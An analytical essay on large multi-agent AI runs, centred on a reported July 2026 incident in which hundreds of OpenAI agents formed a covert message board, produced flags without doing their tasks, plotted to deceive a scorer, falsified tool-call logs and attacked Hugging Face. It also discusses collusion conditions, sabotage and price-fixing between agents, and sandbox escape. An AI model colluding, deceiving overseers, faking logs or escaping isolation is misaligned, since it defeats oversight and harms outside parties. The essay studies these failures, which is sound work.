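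However, they all used the same internal store of software packages. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, found it could leave messages there and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by July 13 about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They soon learned how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they started projects to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, grew out of one of these projects. The agents hoped material stored there would reveal how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them took part.

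As far as the investigators could tell, no scorer was reading the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The flag was supposed to prove that an agent had used the specified flaw, but it proved only that the agent had the flag. Lean leaves much less room for this kind of cheating because a valid proof is itself the result people wanted.

One agent soon became the board's coordinator. It had a large budget and the same task as the board's founder, took over the founder's notes, and began assigning work to others. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. It had less power than an orchestrator, because it hadn't started the other agents and they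 could ignore it. Agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

Agents argued over shared equipment, and impersonation became enough of a problem that they invented a scheme for signing messages.

The experiments on teams assumed that the logs were accurate, but in this case about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified to show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler uses. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The model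 often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators warn that it may have made their coordination look more impressive than it was.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Drexler was considering systems that people rely on to check one another. These agents did not have that role, so the incident is not a test of his proposal, but his five conditions still help explain it.

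| Condition that favours collusion | In July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Absent. About 1,200 agents used the board. |
| Partial collusion is enough | Present. One agent's discovery helped all the others, and nobody needed everyone to join. |
| Similar actors | Present. About 95% ran on one research model, and many had the same kind of impossible task. |
| Repeated decisions in full view | Present. Agents with stable names dealt with each other publicly for days. |
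| Everyone knows the situation | Increasingly present. Agents posted their tasks, remaining budgets and findings. |

The number of agents was the only factor that should have made collusion harder, and it didn't. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Large numbers protect people only if some members have a reason to object and a way to make their objection effective.

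Experiments by Anthropic show that copies of one model don't automatically share a purpose. In one experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested assumed they were being deliberately obstructed and began sabotaging the other copies' work. With the newest model, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In July, by contrast, the agents with impossible tasks had nearly the same objective, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all.

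Another experiment gave three to eight agents competing products to sell. When the agents had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost at once. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Blocking messages therefore does not always prevent coordination, because agents can coordinate through anything they can all see.

### One actor or a broken wall

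Some observers saw something close to a single actor. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who was not an investigator, describing a "complex mini-society" in OpenAI's infrastructure, and reports that an Anthropic researcher was struck by how much the agents put collective efforts above individual goals. The agents divided the attack into specialised tasks and reached milestones that the investigators thought no single agent of similar ability could have reached. They also knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

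That inclination may have come from training. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI's Noam Brown has said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message those agents and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. This is close to the joint training that critics of the services model worried about. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish whether it caused the behaviour, because the behaviour's origins in training were outside their remit and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained the research model.

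Other evidence points to a failure of isolation. Without the message board, hundreds of agents could not have mounted a joint attack. Anthropic's 1,000 agents were deliberately given a communication channel and worked behind a gateway, with every command checked. Martin presents that run as a success for safety boundaries. OpenAI said it responded by slowing some research and strengthening security and monitoring, which also fits this explanation.

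But isolation had already failed once. In late June, agents were leaving each other messages in the same kind of store. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted experiments the next day, and by the evening of July 8 new agents had set up new boards. The founder of the main board didn't know about an earlier one from the same run, so different copies of the model had found similar solutions to similar problems, rather than one group surviving and regrouping.

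collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they used an old German wiki to share answers to a timed research task. Activity plummeted a day after OpenAI employees found out, probably because the company stepped in. This suggests that blocking a channel can work, but only after someone finds it.

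Faulty isolation explains how the agents could meet, and their common objective and willingness to help one another explain what they did next. Better engineering would probably have prevented this attack by keeping the agents apart, but Drexler hoped that the parts of such a system would differ enough to restrain one another even when they met.

Relying on isolation alone also becomes riskier with scale. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they can't communicate, one agent escapes on average. The chance that at least one does is

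1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and if that agent can tell the rest, there is a 63% chance that all of them can follow.

Developers can also try to make agents less inclined to escape their sandboxes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement is large but hard to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than most recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested.

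### How firmly the tasks were bounded

In every run, the firmest limits came from outside the agents. Sandboxes and gateways restricted what they could access, and Lean or a test suite determined whether the work was finished. The division of work between agents was much looser. Helpers in the second Fermat run created their own subtasks. Cursor let its agents change code outside their assigned areas, and Carlini's agents ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended.

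Looser limits can improve results. In another experiment in *Patterns and problems*, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Separate agents that had to search assigned places found 21, using 6.5 million. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the separate agents. But roughly half of the group's finds were outside the assigned places, and inside them the two methods were about equally efficient. Much of the group's advantage therefore seems to have come from its freedom to choose where to search, which gives developers a reason to grant that freedom.

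On paper, the July agents had more narrowly defined tasks than any of these teams. Each had one target, one permitted method and a limited budget. The limit on method failed because agents doubted the task was possible and looked for another way to pass. Individual budgets didn't limit the joint project either, since the board's founder could hand its work to an agent with more budget left. Most of the agents stopped on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

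Large runs therefore only partly meet the standard of bounded tasks. Their outer limits can be strong, but the scope of an individual agent's work shifts during the run. Drexler also wanted developers to penalize side effects. The accounts of these runs describe ways to block or detect unwanted actions, but no such penalty in the agents' objectives.

### Who chose the direction

People chose the goals of all the successful runs and made some of the most important decisions along the way. Peng chose priorities for the first Fermat team, and Carlini saw how to break up the kernel. In the second Fermat run, people contributed mainly beforehand, by supplying the milestones and the rough route. The lead then decided to shelve 47 of the 60 statements and later to put three-quarters of its helpers on a theorem that had looked almost hopeless. The only messages it received from outside the team during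 the run were 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which also encouraged it to keep going.

That choice carried little risk. A bad allocation would have wasted computing, but Lean would still have rejected a bad proof. A company that let an orchestrator reallocate its research budget would be delegating a strategic decision, and might not find out for months that the decision was poor.

Drexler wanted people to choose the direction from options that AI systems prepare, but none of the accounts describes agents stopping to offer such a choice. In these runs, people set the goal, and agents made more and more of the decisions about how to reach it. People still make the most important choice under this arrangement, provided that the agents keep to the goal. In July, hundreds of agents decided to understand and defeat the scorer instead of exploiting the particular flaw OpenAI had assigned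 to each of them. Nobody at OpenAI had a chance to reject that plan before agents began carrying it out.

### What a few chosen runs can't show

Companies choose which of their runs to publish and have good reasons to pick impressive ones. They usually mention failures only in passing. Martin mentions that when agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The July attack became public because it harmed another company. Because of how these cases became public, they don't show how often runs succeed or how often they involve misconduct.

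The successes also don't establish that large teams were necessary. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown gave the team arrangement less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest. OpenAI hadn't tested whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because such runs cost too much to repeat. Understanding AI also cites an estimate by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who puts the exponent λ for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol between 0.5 and 0.7. If speed grows as the number of agents to the power λ, going from 10 agents to 1,000 makes the work

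100^0.5 = 10 to 100^0.7 ≈ 25

times faster, with 100 times as many agents. Large teams mainly buy speed, and most users have little reason to pay for so much of it.

ExploitGym was also an unusual setting. Many of its tasks were impossible, the agents' job was hacking, and most of the agents on the board ran on a very persistent model that OpenAI never intended to release. The 90% figure applies to agents already active on the board, many of which had looked for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (an invented number, but in the right range), the 700 attackers were about 2% of them.

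An ordinary job, in which a coding agent starts three subagents to read files and finishes ten minutes later, differs from all of these cases. It is shorter, uses fewer agents and often has a user who looks at the result. It also usually has no proof checker, no hidden test suite and no monitor reviewing every action. Nobody has published a random sample of such jobs that would show how often subagents exceed their instructions.
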